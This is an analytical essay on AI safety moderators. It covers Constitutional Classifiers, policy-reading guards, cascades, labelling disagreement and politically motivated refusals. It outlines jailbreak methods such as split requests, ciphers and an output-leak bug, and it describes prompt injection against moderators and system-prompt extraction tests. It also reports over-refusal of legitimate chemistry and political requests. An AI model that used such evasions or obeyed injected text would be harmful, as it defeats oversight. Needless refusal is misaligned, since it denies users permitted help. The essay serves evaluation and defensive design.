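These figures come from one agent on one set of tasks, and small differences, such as that between the sandbox and normal predictions, may be due to chance. The drop in task completion with irrelevant or reversed text is much larger. A developer who sends a moderator's explanations to another model, as DynaGuard's developers did, could include irrelevant explanations as a control and measure both safety and task completion. If the irrelevant text worked equally well, the developer could send the agent only the word "blocked" and skip writing the explanation.

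## When an opaque filter is the better choice

An operator may decide that people, like agents, need to see only the word "blocked". Opaque filters are fast and cheap to run. They can be very accurate when the definition of a harm is settled and labelled examples are plentiful, and a bare refusal gives little help to someone trying to get around the filter. These are good reasons to use an opaque filter for a public chatbot that mainly has to stop a few serious kinds of misuse. But some of them support only leaving out written explanations, while others support keeping the policy fixed or secret.

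### What speed and accuracy require

Moderators that explain their decisions are slow mostly because they have to generate the explanations. SafetyAnalyst takes about six seconds per prompt because it generates long lists of effects. LeanGuard, which generates no text, was at least as accurate as a reasoning guard while using about a hundredth of the computation. Explanations are even less practical for a moderator that checks an answer as the user reads it, because it would have to generate new ones every few words.

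However, a moderator can apply a written policy without giving reasons for its verdicts. CoPE returns a single digit, and PolicyGuard-4B judges an agent's actions against a written rule in 23 milliseconds. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. Its F1 rose by 61 points on PolicyGuardBench and 18 points on DynaBench, both of which supply the rules with each item. So an operator who needs a verdict in a fraction of a second has a reason to give up written rationales but can still keep an editable policy.

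Accuracy favours a trained classifier only while the policy stays the same. OpenAI itself concedes that a classifier trained on enough good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but those labels are correct only for the policy that the annotators applied. Suppose an operator with 50,000 labels edits the policy and, as with the hospital's edit, the correct verdict changes on 4% of messages. About 2,000 labels are now wrong, and someone has to find them before retraining the classifier.

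### A written standard behind a filter that gives no reasons

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are hard to classify as either interpretable or opaque because they learn from a written standard but give no reasons for their verdicts. The standard, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution, lists categories of content to block and to allow. The published example covers chemical weapons. It refers to the schedules of controlled chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention and names dozens of harmless subjects, such as the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and water purification.

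A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes prompts and answers for each category. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, disguises some of them with known jailbreaks, and fine-tunes one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. The second classifier updates its score after every token, and the system cuts off the answer if the score passes a threshold. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system failed to block 3.3%, and in another 1.2% it released harmful information before cutting off the answer.

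Anthropic changes the standard by editing the constitution, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without collecting new labels by hand. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had tended to block. A revision takes effect only after retraining, so this method is slower than editing the text that a policy-reading classifier receives with each message.

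Sharma and colleagues describe the classifiers' intended behaviour as interpretable, because people can examine the constitution's categories. The constitution does make the intended behaviour transparent, but people can't tell from it whether the trained classifier behaves as intended on a particular message, or why it gave the message a high score.

The prototype was robust but impractical. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

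A later version, trained only to detect chemical-weapons content, was much more usable. In an automated test, it raised the share of jailbreak attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. It increased the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

The researchers also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, with and without a chain of thought. Their trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any prompted version. This is good evidence for training over prompting, but weaker evidence against reasoning, because the comparison didn't include a classifier trained to reason. The trained classifiers also used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a prompted classifier that wrote only a one-word answer cost more, so leaving out the reasoning can't explain the whole saving.

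### The 2026 version

Attackers later found ways past the two separate classifiers. Some spread a request across harmless-looking text, and others got the main model to write answers that made sense only alongside the prompt. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute than the earlier design.

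To reduce the cost, the team added a linear probe that uses the internal numbers the main model produces anyway as it writes. The probe checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's formula is even simpler than SafetyAnalyst's, but its verdict isn't traceable because nobody can say what most of the inputs mean. With SafetyAnalyst, a reviewer can dispute an input such as the claim that a financial loss is likely.

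The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
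| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. The 3.5 in the table is relative to the last generation of classifiers, not to the model they guard. If the last generation added about 24% to the compute needed to run the main model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the new system would add less than 1%. An operator would find it hard to get overhead that low from a moderator that writes reasons for every message.

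The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the last-generation system had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore can't come from the new design. The system with the probe also refused slightly more often than the two-stage system without it.

The security figures are encouraging but uncertain. The lowest vulnerability rate comes from one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.028 per 1,000, which is worse than the previous generation's rate. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme eventually found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

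### Which legitimate users the filter blocks

A filter that refuses 0.05% of all requests, or 500 in a million, may refuse some users much more often. The overall rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together, and it averages over users who mostly never ask about anything close to a weapon. If scientists working near the filter's boundary sent 1% of the requests and received all the refusals, the filter would refuse 5% of their requests.

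The 2025 results show how unevenly false alarms can fall. These figures are for the classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons constitution.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from chatbot users | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
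| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The 0.38% is just 19 conversations in the sample. The main model had already refused 3.6% of the chemistry-related conversations, so the classifiers nearly doubled the refusals there. The classifiers also blocked one in four harmless graduate-level questions.

Sharma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which supports their explanation. The probe in the 2026 system may have a similar weakness, because Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The second stage can correct some of these errors before the user sees a refusal.

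A broader standard also produces more false positives. With a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved 2025 method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the increase from the chemical-weapons version.

Biologists and security researchers face the same kind of problem, since a question about how a pathogen spreads or how an exploit works can serve defence as well as attack. The chemistry figures don't predict their refusal rates, which depend on where the constitution's boundaries lie and how well the classifier handles the field. So few users are specialists that the average refusal rate will almost certainly be low, even if specialists are often refused. A laboratory that wants to show that its filter doesn't block legitimate research should therefore report a separate rate for each profession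 and have specialists check which refusals were mistakes.

### What a blocked user can be told

A company can use an opaque filter and still notify users when the filter intervenes, as Anthropic does for rerouted Fable 5 requests. A chemist who receives a notice knows that a weaker answer may be the result of rerouting and can look for help elsewhere, but also needs to know the filter's rule in order to appeal.

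A classifier trained for one subject can supply some of that information, because the operator can write "this request may concern chemical weapons" into the notice in advance. This notice is about as informative as one of Llama Guard's category codes and takes no extra computing time.

But even a single-subject classifier can enforce more than one rule. The 2025 prompt classifier also blocks any attempt to teach the main model a cipher or an invented language, whatever the message contains, because attackers use codes to hide their requests. The classifier's instructions list this rule separately from the chemical-weapons topics. Someone who asked for help with a puzzle in code might therefore receive a warning about chemical weapons and not know what to change. The classifier returns the same verdict for both rules, so the operator couldn't automatically send a more accurate notice without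 training the classifier to distinguish them.

A useful notice could state the general rule, how to appeal, whether the system blocked the prompt or stopped the answer, and the name of any replacement model. None of this reveals the classifier's score or the words that raised it. For most rules, highlighting those words would help users more than attackers, but for weapons, an operator could reasonably show the highlight only to the person who reviews the appeal.

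The 2026 refusal figures can't show whether users understand such notices, because the team collected the figures for its final system in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. A trial of the notices would have to measure how many users with legitimate requests successfully rephrased their requests or won an appeal.

### Whether secrecy helps

Operators have a security reason to disclose little about their rules. Someone who knows a rule's exact limit can stay just within it. If a service blocks accounts that send more than 20 identical messages an hour, a spammer who knows the number can send 20 and avoid the block. EU law reflects this kind of concern to some extent, since its duty to give reasons exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content.

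One drawback of hidden rules is that the people they affect can't help correct them. A chemistry teacher who could read the list of harmless subjects might notice that it left out a standard classroom experiment, but if the list were secret, the teacher would see only refusals. The operator's data might not show the gap either, since teachers who get refusals may stop asking.

An operator can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the policy but keeping private the trained classifier's parameters, its threshold and the scores it gives to individual messages. An attacker who had all of these could test thousands of wordings privately and see which ones come closest to passing. An attacker who has only the policy must try each wording on the live service, where the operator can notice the attempts and close the account.

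Publishing a general policy on weapons reveals very little, because anyone who wants help with a chemical weapon already knows that the service forbids it. A limit on bulk messages is different, because knowing the exact number would help a spammer. An operator could publish the rule and keep the number secret.

Anthropic's practice roughly follows this division. Sharma and colleagues publish a full example constitution and the classifiers' instructions, but omit some details of the system for security reasons. The 2026 probe is also hard to copy, because an outsider would need the main model's internal numbers to run it.

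The 2025 attack programme offers some evidence that a filter can remain robust when attackers know some details about it. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their submitted answers had met the success criterion and let them try once more. They still found no universal jailbreak. But this version was robust partly because it refused 44% of traffic, and without a comparison group that lacked the information, the programme can't show how much disclosure helped the attackers.

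Outside testing also exposed an implementation error, unrelated to the classifier's judgement, that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic found the error while investigating a report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. An operator that kept its whole system secret would have fewer well-intentioned people looking for such errors.

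### Messages that try to instruct the moderator

A moderator that reads a written policy is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model is supposed to process. For example, a message might tell the moderator that the policy has changed. Keeping the policy secret doesn't address this weakness. An operator might prefer a trained filter that doesn't take instructions, although attackers can still find wordings that it misclassifies.

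OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's resistance to a related attack. The system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and the user's message tried to make the model say it anyway. In its 2025 technical report, OpenAI gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (base model) | 0.780 | 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.728 | 0.512 |

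The specialised models did worse at both sizes, and the smaller one failed nearly half the time. OpenAI doesn't know why. However, the larger safeguard model did better than its base model on a test of whether users could extract the system message, scoring 0.993 compared with 0.832.

OpenAI measured all these scores in chat, a use it doesn't recommend for these models, and not in classification, where the model labels a message under a policy. The scores therefore don't show how often text in a message could cause gpt-oss-safeguard to misclassify it, but they are a good reason to check. The hospital could take 100 messages that its classifier correctly flags, add a sentence to each claiming that the hospital has approved the message, and count how many verdicts change. Each change would be a clear failure, because the added sentence is part of the user's message and doesn't change the policy.

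### Using a fast filter to choose what a slow moderator reads

An operator can combine moderators in a cascade, where a fast filter checks every message and passes selected ones to a slower, more accurate moderator.

The earlier example of a service that handles a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, illustrates the benefit. Its single moderator caught 900 harmful messages and raised 9,990 false alarms. Suppose instead that a fast filter sends 95% of the harmful messages and 5% of the harmless ones to a slower moderator, which flags 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

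| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed to the slower moderator | 950 | 49,950 |
| Blocked | about 900 | about 500 |

The cascade catches as many harmful messages with about a twentieth of the false alarms, and the slower moderator processes only 5% of the traffic. In practice, the moderator's false-positive rate would probably be above 1%, because the harmless messages it receives are the ones that look suspicious. It also never receives the 50 harmful messages that the fast filter let through, so a better moderator couldn't catch them.

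Developers differ in how they choose which exchanges to send to a second stage of review. Anthropic's probe selects those that look like jailbreak attempts, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic in the 2026 trial. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology safeguards start with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. Selecting by topic is harder to evade with clever wording, but it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

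OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner also assesses only what smaller classifiers select. It sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for its verdict and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. This works for a forum post, which a moderator can remove a minute later, but less well for dangerous instructions, which a user may already have copied.

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model takes the operator's policy as input and can moderate quickly or slowly. It is separate from SingGuard-NSFA, the guard for agent workflows. In fast mode, it returns a verdict and the rule involved. In slow mode, it gives a provisional verdict, checks the content against each rule in writing, and then gives a final answer. In hybrid mode, it first answers "safe" or "unsafe" and continues to the written check only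 if its confidence in that answer is below a threshold. Like OpenGuardrails, it calculates this confidence from the relative probabilities of the two words.

The table shows F1 on conventional tests and accuracy on a test with changing policies, all in percent.

| Mode | Seconds per item | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Changing policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 72.0 |
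| Hybrid | 0.67 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 73.8 |
| Slow | 7.28 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 74.2 |

Written checking made little difference on conventional harms and slightly lowered the score for responses. It helped more with changing policies, raising the score by 2.2 points, but took 17 times as long. Hybrid mode kept most of that gain and took about a quarter of a second. For an operator with a conventional policy, fast mode would be the sensible choice.

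Slow mode was still often wrong on unfamiliar rules. When a new rule forbade normally safe content, it was right only 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.2% in fast mode. When the policy allowed normally unsafe content, it was right 72.2% of the time, slightly less than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, at 73.8%. An operator who wants to permit something unusual may therefore get more over-blocking from the specialised guard, even when it checks every rule in writing.

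Bai and colleagues found that the model's provisional verdict, given in its first word, could bias the written check that followed, because the model sometimes just rationalised that verdict. They reduced this bias by leaving the first word out of the reinforcement-learning update and rewarding the final answer. The check can then overturn the provisional verdict, but a reviewer still can't assume that the check did more than justify it.

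Hybrid mode also gives reasons for few of its verdicts. Its average time implies that it wrote out a check for fewer than one item in ten. The rest, including any mistakes the model was confident about, got a single word. A blocked user with a clear case for appeal could therefore easily get no explanation.

Whether the right items get a second look depends on calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated guard is correct on about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped by confidence. A guard that is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 60% of the time has an error of 35 points, and in hybrid mode it would rarely check its mistakes.

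Errors of that size are common when a guard processes input in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of three new kinds of input. They trained their own guard to be no more confident about a case than its performance on other versions of that case justified, and they penalized overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Together with the rest of the training, this reduced the error by 35 points on average. An operator who can't retrain a guard should at least measure its calibration on the service's own messages before using its confidence to decide what to check.

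A cascade that sends suspicious messages to a slower moderator has an advantage for blocked users. If the fast filter can only allow a message or escalate it, every refusal comes from the slower moderator, which could cite a rule and write a rationale for each one while reading only about 5% of the traffic. Anthropic's second stage returns a score instead, but an operator could replace it with a policy-reading classifier. Messages that the fast filter allows would still pass without an explanation, so the operator should send a small random sample of them to the slower moderator to see what the filter misses.

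## What a correct verdict is when people and policies disagree

To count a filter's mistakes in a sample of messages it allowed, an operator must compare each verdict with the correct one. On a benchmark, the correct verdict is a label that someone assigned by applying a policy, written or unwritten.

### What a label describes

A label can describe the text of a message or the consequences of answering it. The message "My neighbour left a note saying 'I will kill you'. How do I report it?" contains a threat, but a helpful answer would do no harm. "How do I get drugs through airport security?" contains nothing violent, hateful or sexual, but a helpful answer would assist a crime. A moderator built to judge text will score poorly on a test whose labels describe the consequences of answering, even if it judges text well.

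The comparison of guards in *ConsisGuard* shows how large this effect can be. The figures are F1 scores, in percent.

| Moderator | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 79.0 | 9.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 98.9 |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 98.7 |

The three moderators score within eight points of one another on OpenAI's set, whose labels follow OpenAI's own taxonomy. On HarmBench, a set of requests meant to elicit harmful answers, OpenAI's service scores 89 points below the others. A request for malware breaks none of the five top-level rules that Markov and colleagues describe, though answering it could do harm.

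The size of the gap is uncertain. Li and colleagues measured an F1 of 47.9% for the same service on 159 HarmBench prompts. If every prompt in both tests was harmful, the service caught about 31% of them in this test and about 5% in the other. The two teams may have tested different prompts or versions of the service. Li and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's set, ToxicChat and the Aegis test set from their comparison, because those sets label the content of the prompt, while SafetyAnalyst judges the effects of answering it.

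The low score matters to an operator who wants to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous help, because the service would miss most requests for such help. The score is weak evidence of how well the service would find threats on a forum.

Benchmarks that test the same thing can differ in how much risk they allow. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) finds more inconsistency between benchmarks for prompts than for responses. It suggests this is because some benchmarks allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the main model will answer them safely, while others block them before the model sees them.

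Labels can also reflect a country's laws or a company's terms of use. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories taken from 16 company policies and eight regulatory frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China. One prompt gives a bank's assistant a customer's income, debts and credit score and asks it to decide on a $50,000 loan. The benchmark's general scoring rule gives full marks only for a refusal, which a bank that lawfully automates such decisions would call over-blocking.

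Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, because jurisdictions and uses have different requirements. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks make clear whose values define harm, and credits this taxonomy with doing so by building on named regulations and policies. Because these sources are named, the bank can also drop the categories that don't apply to it and recalculate the scores.

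### Two guards that treat "needs caution" differently

Two guard models from NVIDIA come close to a controlled experiment on this point. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had 12 annotators label conversations under a taxonomy that included "needs caution", a category for ambiguous cases. About 13% of the examples received that label. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard on this data twice, once with "needs caution" treated as unsafe (the Defensive version) and once with it treated as safe (the Permissive version).

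The AIR-Bench scores below come from Li and colleagues and the others from *ConsisGuard*. All are F1, in percent.

| Test set | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 83.4 | 62.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.5 | 71.5 |
| HarmBench prompts | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| ToxicChat | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 67.5 | 74.7 |

AIR-Bench labels all its prompts risky, so its scores depend entirely on recall. They imply that Defensive flagged about 72% of the prompts and Permissive 45%, a difference of roughly 1,500 prompts. A benchmark of borderline requests that the policy allows would probably have reversed the ranking.

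The two guards are almost equally good at telling more harmful content from less harmful content. Ghosh and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, as 0.844 for Defensive and 0.847 for Permissive on OpenAI's set, and 0.941 for both on their own. The guards therefore seem to rank content in much the same way but use different thresholds. An operator could probably make one behave much like the other by moving its threshold. Which guard is more accurate depends on how someone decides to treat the ambiguous cases.

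### Error, ambiguity and different values

Annotators in the Aegis project agreed with one another about 74% of the time. People who label the same item differently may have made a mistake, read an unclear rule in different ways, or disagreed about what a moderator should allow.

| Source of disagreement | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | The annotator changes the label on rereading the message and the rule | Correct the label; retrain or replace careless annotators |
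| Ambiguous policy | Careful annotators interpret the rule differently, and agree once its author clarifies it | Rewrite the rule and add the case as an example |
| Different values | Annotators agree on what the rule means but not on whether it is right | Decide whose standard applies, and keep a record of the disagreement |

Using the wrong remedy can make things worse. If a developer treats a sincere disagreement as an error and corrects it, the data will look cleaner, but the moderator will enforce one side's view and nobody will know there was another. Rewriting a rule won't help if the annotator isn't reading it.

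An operator can separate the causes of disagreement by asking annotators two questions. The hospital could ask whether a patient's message breaks M1, its rule against personal medical advice, and then whether the hospital ought to forbid such messages. Disagreement about the first question points to error or an unclear rule, while disagreement about the second points to different values. In many datasets, annotators judge only whether an item is "harmful", which mixes the two questions.

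The WildGuardTest annotations partly test whether carelessness explains disagreement between annotators. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators about each of 1,725 prompts and responses. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 on whether the response was a refusal, but 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether the response was harmful. General carelessness would have affected all three questions, so the lower agreement on harm suggests that the standard was unclear or contested, though the figures can't show which.

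Rao and colleagues kept the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. This is common practice, but it removes some of the hardest cases from the test. A majority of three is also an unreliable measure of what most people think about the contested items that remain. If 40% of people would call a message unsafe, a random panel of three will label it unsafe 35% of the time, and two such panels will give it different labels 46% of the time. A guard may therefore be marked wrong on this message only because of which three people labelled it.

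### How safety ratings vary between groups

Larger panels reduce this problem. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States from several ethnic and age groups to rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 unreliable raters, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

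A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and other experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Each conversation had more than 100 raters, so a few careless ones can't explain such a one-sided difference. The experts may have read the rules more strictly or had different values. Either way, a moderator trained on the expert labels would be much stricter than one trained on the crowd's.

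Ethnic groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. On a standard reliability measure, Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups did. When agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. Which group agreed most therefore depends on the measure. A developer who replaced each group with its majority opinion would lose the disagreement within it. The groups were small, from 13 to 25 people. Aroyo and colleagues add that some demographic characteristics influenced ratings more than others.

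They concede that they can't yet separate sincere disagreement from noise. They removed raters for, among other reasons, working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But someone who honestly thinks that nothing a chatbot says is unsafe would also use one label throughout, as would someone clicking through for the money. Questions with undisputed answers would help, because a rater who says that an English conversation isn't in English probably isn't reading, whatever their views on safety.

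### A separate class for disputed content

Developers can record some of this disagreement in the labels by adding a class for disputed content. Qwen3Guard, for example, has a "controversial" class that counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The Qwen team built the "controversial" class from disagreements between models, not between people. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples, which make a model more permissive, and the other with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and items on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The team used a larger Qwen model to help clean up the result.

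The class therefore contains items near a classifier's boundary. People may disagree about many of them, but others could be there because of odd wording or errors in the original labels. The method can also miss real controversies, because Qwen models supplied many of the original labels. If those labels consistently favored one side of a moral dispute, the permissive and strict models would probably both learn to favor that side and give the same verdict.

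Still, the extra class makes the guard more adaptable. The 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 71.1% on ToxicChat when trained without the class, and 80.9% when trained with it and run in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, strict mode raised the score from 86.1% to 90.9%.

The headline average overstates the benefit. The report gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 of 90.0% on seven English sets of prompts, but it uses whichever mode scored better on each set. If either mode is used throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival guard, PolyGuard. Neither mode is a safe default for other languages. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same version scored 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, but on another multilingual test, RTP-LX, its F1 across 30 less common languages was 43.9% in loose mode and 83.9% in strict mode.

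An operator should therefore choose the mode by testing both on messages labelled under its own policy. The choice can vary by category of harm, since Qwen3Guard also outputs the category. For example, an operator could block controversial content about self-harm but allow controversial content about violence.

### The argument from plural values

If some disagreement is about values, no single standard will suit everyone. That is why Li and colleagues proposed fitting SafetyAnalyst's weights to particular communities. The argument for steerability needs roughly four premises, the last of which is usually left unstated:

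1. People who understand the facts and the rules still disagree about what a moderator should allow.
2. A moderator with one fixed standard imposes some people's answer on everyone else.
3. A steerable moderator can apply each community's standard correctly.
4. Whoever sets the standard belongs to the community it governs, or acts on its behalf.

If all four are true, a steerable moderator respects plural values better than a fixed one.

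The DICES ratings make it likely that people disagree because their values differ, though the ratings don't separate values from other causes. But some common examples of steering don't involve a conflict of values. Li and colleagues mention stricter rules on violent and sexual content for children than for adults. Most adults would accept both sets of rules, so the reason to have two is that the users differ.

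A fixed standard also imposes someone's answer, at least where users have no alternative. People who can choose among five chatbots with different fixed filters have some of the freedom that steerability is meant to give, but an employee or a patient who must use the chatbot provided doesn't.

Moderators vary in how well they apply each community's standard, and many often fail in tests that change the policy. A community may also have no single standard. If 60 of its 100 members want the moderator to allow a question and 40 want it blocked, a moderator fitted to the majority gives 40 people the wrong verdict. Letting each person choose would solve this for content that affects only that person, such as swearing in a private chat, but not for a request to find someone who has moved away to avoid the user.

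### Who controls the settings

The weakest of the four premises is that the people who set the standard represent those it governs. In nearly all the systems described so far, the operator writes the policy or sets the weights. Li and colleagues propose that developers fit the weights to labels that reflect the developers' "desired values", for example labels from a sample of their customers. The developer still decides whom to ask and whether to use the answers, and people who aren't customers can be harmed too. Even with a perfectly steerable moderator, the hospital could write a policy that protects it from lawsuits by refusing questions that most patients would want answered.

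The same controls can be used for censorship. An employer could add a rule against messages about forming a union as easily as the hospital added its rule about painkillers. With an older classifier, the employer would need thousands of labelled examples. Li and colleagues warn that people could align steerable systems with harmful or biased preferences.

Some released moderators have political categories. Qwen3Guard's list includes "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the Qwen team defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The Aegis taxonomy has "Political campaigning / Misinformation", and in SafetyAnalyst's fitted weights "Political Usage" ranks fourth among 16 categories of harmful action. A political category can serve a legitimate purpose, since false information about where to vote can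 do real harm. Whether it amounts to censorship depends on which statements the developer counts as violations.

Qwen3Guard's team tested the category on PolST, an in-house set of Chinese prompts and responses. On the prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 88.6% in strict mode, compared with 19.8% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for WildGuard. The other guards' low scores reflect a difference in policy and aren't evidence that they are worse at moderation. Without the dataset, outsiders can't check whether the prompts it labels harmful contain falsehoods or true statements that a government dislikes.

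Chatbots' refusals are better evidence of political restriction. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request has three versions that differ only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often models refused the English versions.

| Developer | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
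|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests that involved organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise activities that supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so misunderstanding doesn't explain these refusals.

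The study doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals, because the models also differ in their training data and design. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2017 Chinese cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content that require filtering and penalise companies that don't comply. It says developers apply these restrictions both in training and with filters on their online services. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by such filters as refusals, so their figures mix the models' behaviour with the verdicts of separate moderators.

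These results show that a political restriction can be so narrow that whether someone gets help with a petition depends on which city they name. No customer steered these systems, so the results aren't an example of someone misusing an adjustable moderator, but an operator could get the same distinction from a policy-reading classifier by writing one sentence.

This is a serious objection to the claim that steerability respects plural values, but not a good reason to prefer a fixed filter. A government that wants to censor can train a fixed filter or require companies to do so. A written policy at least leaves a document that a journalist or a court might obtain, while a restriction trained into a model has to be inferred from the model's behaviour. The better response is to limit what operators can do with the controls.

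### Limits on steering

Four limits could constrain an operator who tells the moderator of a general-purpose assistant to block requests for help with lawful petitions.

Fixed prohibitions, such as a provider's ban on sexual images of children, stop an operator from making the moderator too permissive, but this operator is making it stricter. Preventing that would require a list of content that operators may not block. Such a list would be hard to write, because a company may have a good reason to keep its tax assistant from drafting petitions. It would suit general-purpose assistants and public services better. Neither the prohibitions nor the list would bind someone who downloads an open-weight guard and retrains it, so law or contract would have to impose the limits on operators of those systems.

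Publishing the policy would expose the restriction if the policy stated it plainly. But one of AIR-Bench's categories is "Disrupting Social Order", and a rule worded that way could cover a riot or a petition. So the operator would also need to publish borderline examples with their verdicts. Even then, readers couldn't tell whether the operator was applying the policy it had published.

An appeal can correct a mistaken verdict, but a reviewer who applies the operator's rule will uphold the block on the petition, because the verdict is correct under that rule. The EU's duty to give reasons has a similar weakness, since a provider can satisfy it by citing its own terms. To overturn the block, an appeals body would need the power to reject the rule itself. Users who receive a deflection, such as a suggestion to use official channels, may also never realise that the system withheld help, and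 so not know that there is something to appeal. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English.

An outside audit is the most promising way to find a hidden restriction. Auditors could use Liu and colleagues' method, sending pairs of requests that differ only in the place, party or employer named, and comparing the results. They wouldn't need to see the policy or the model's parameters. They should record whether the user got the help requested, because counting only explicit refusals would miss deflections. The method finds only the distinctions that auditors think to test, so people who have had requests blocked should be able to suggest pairs.

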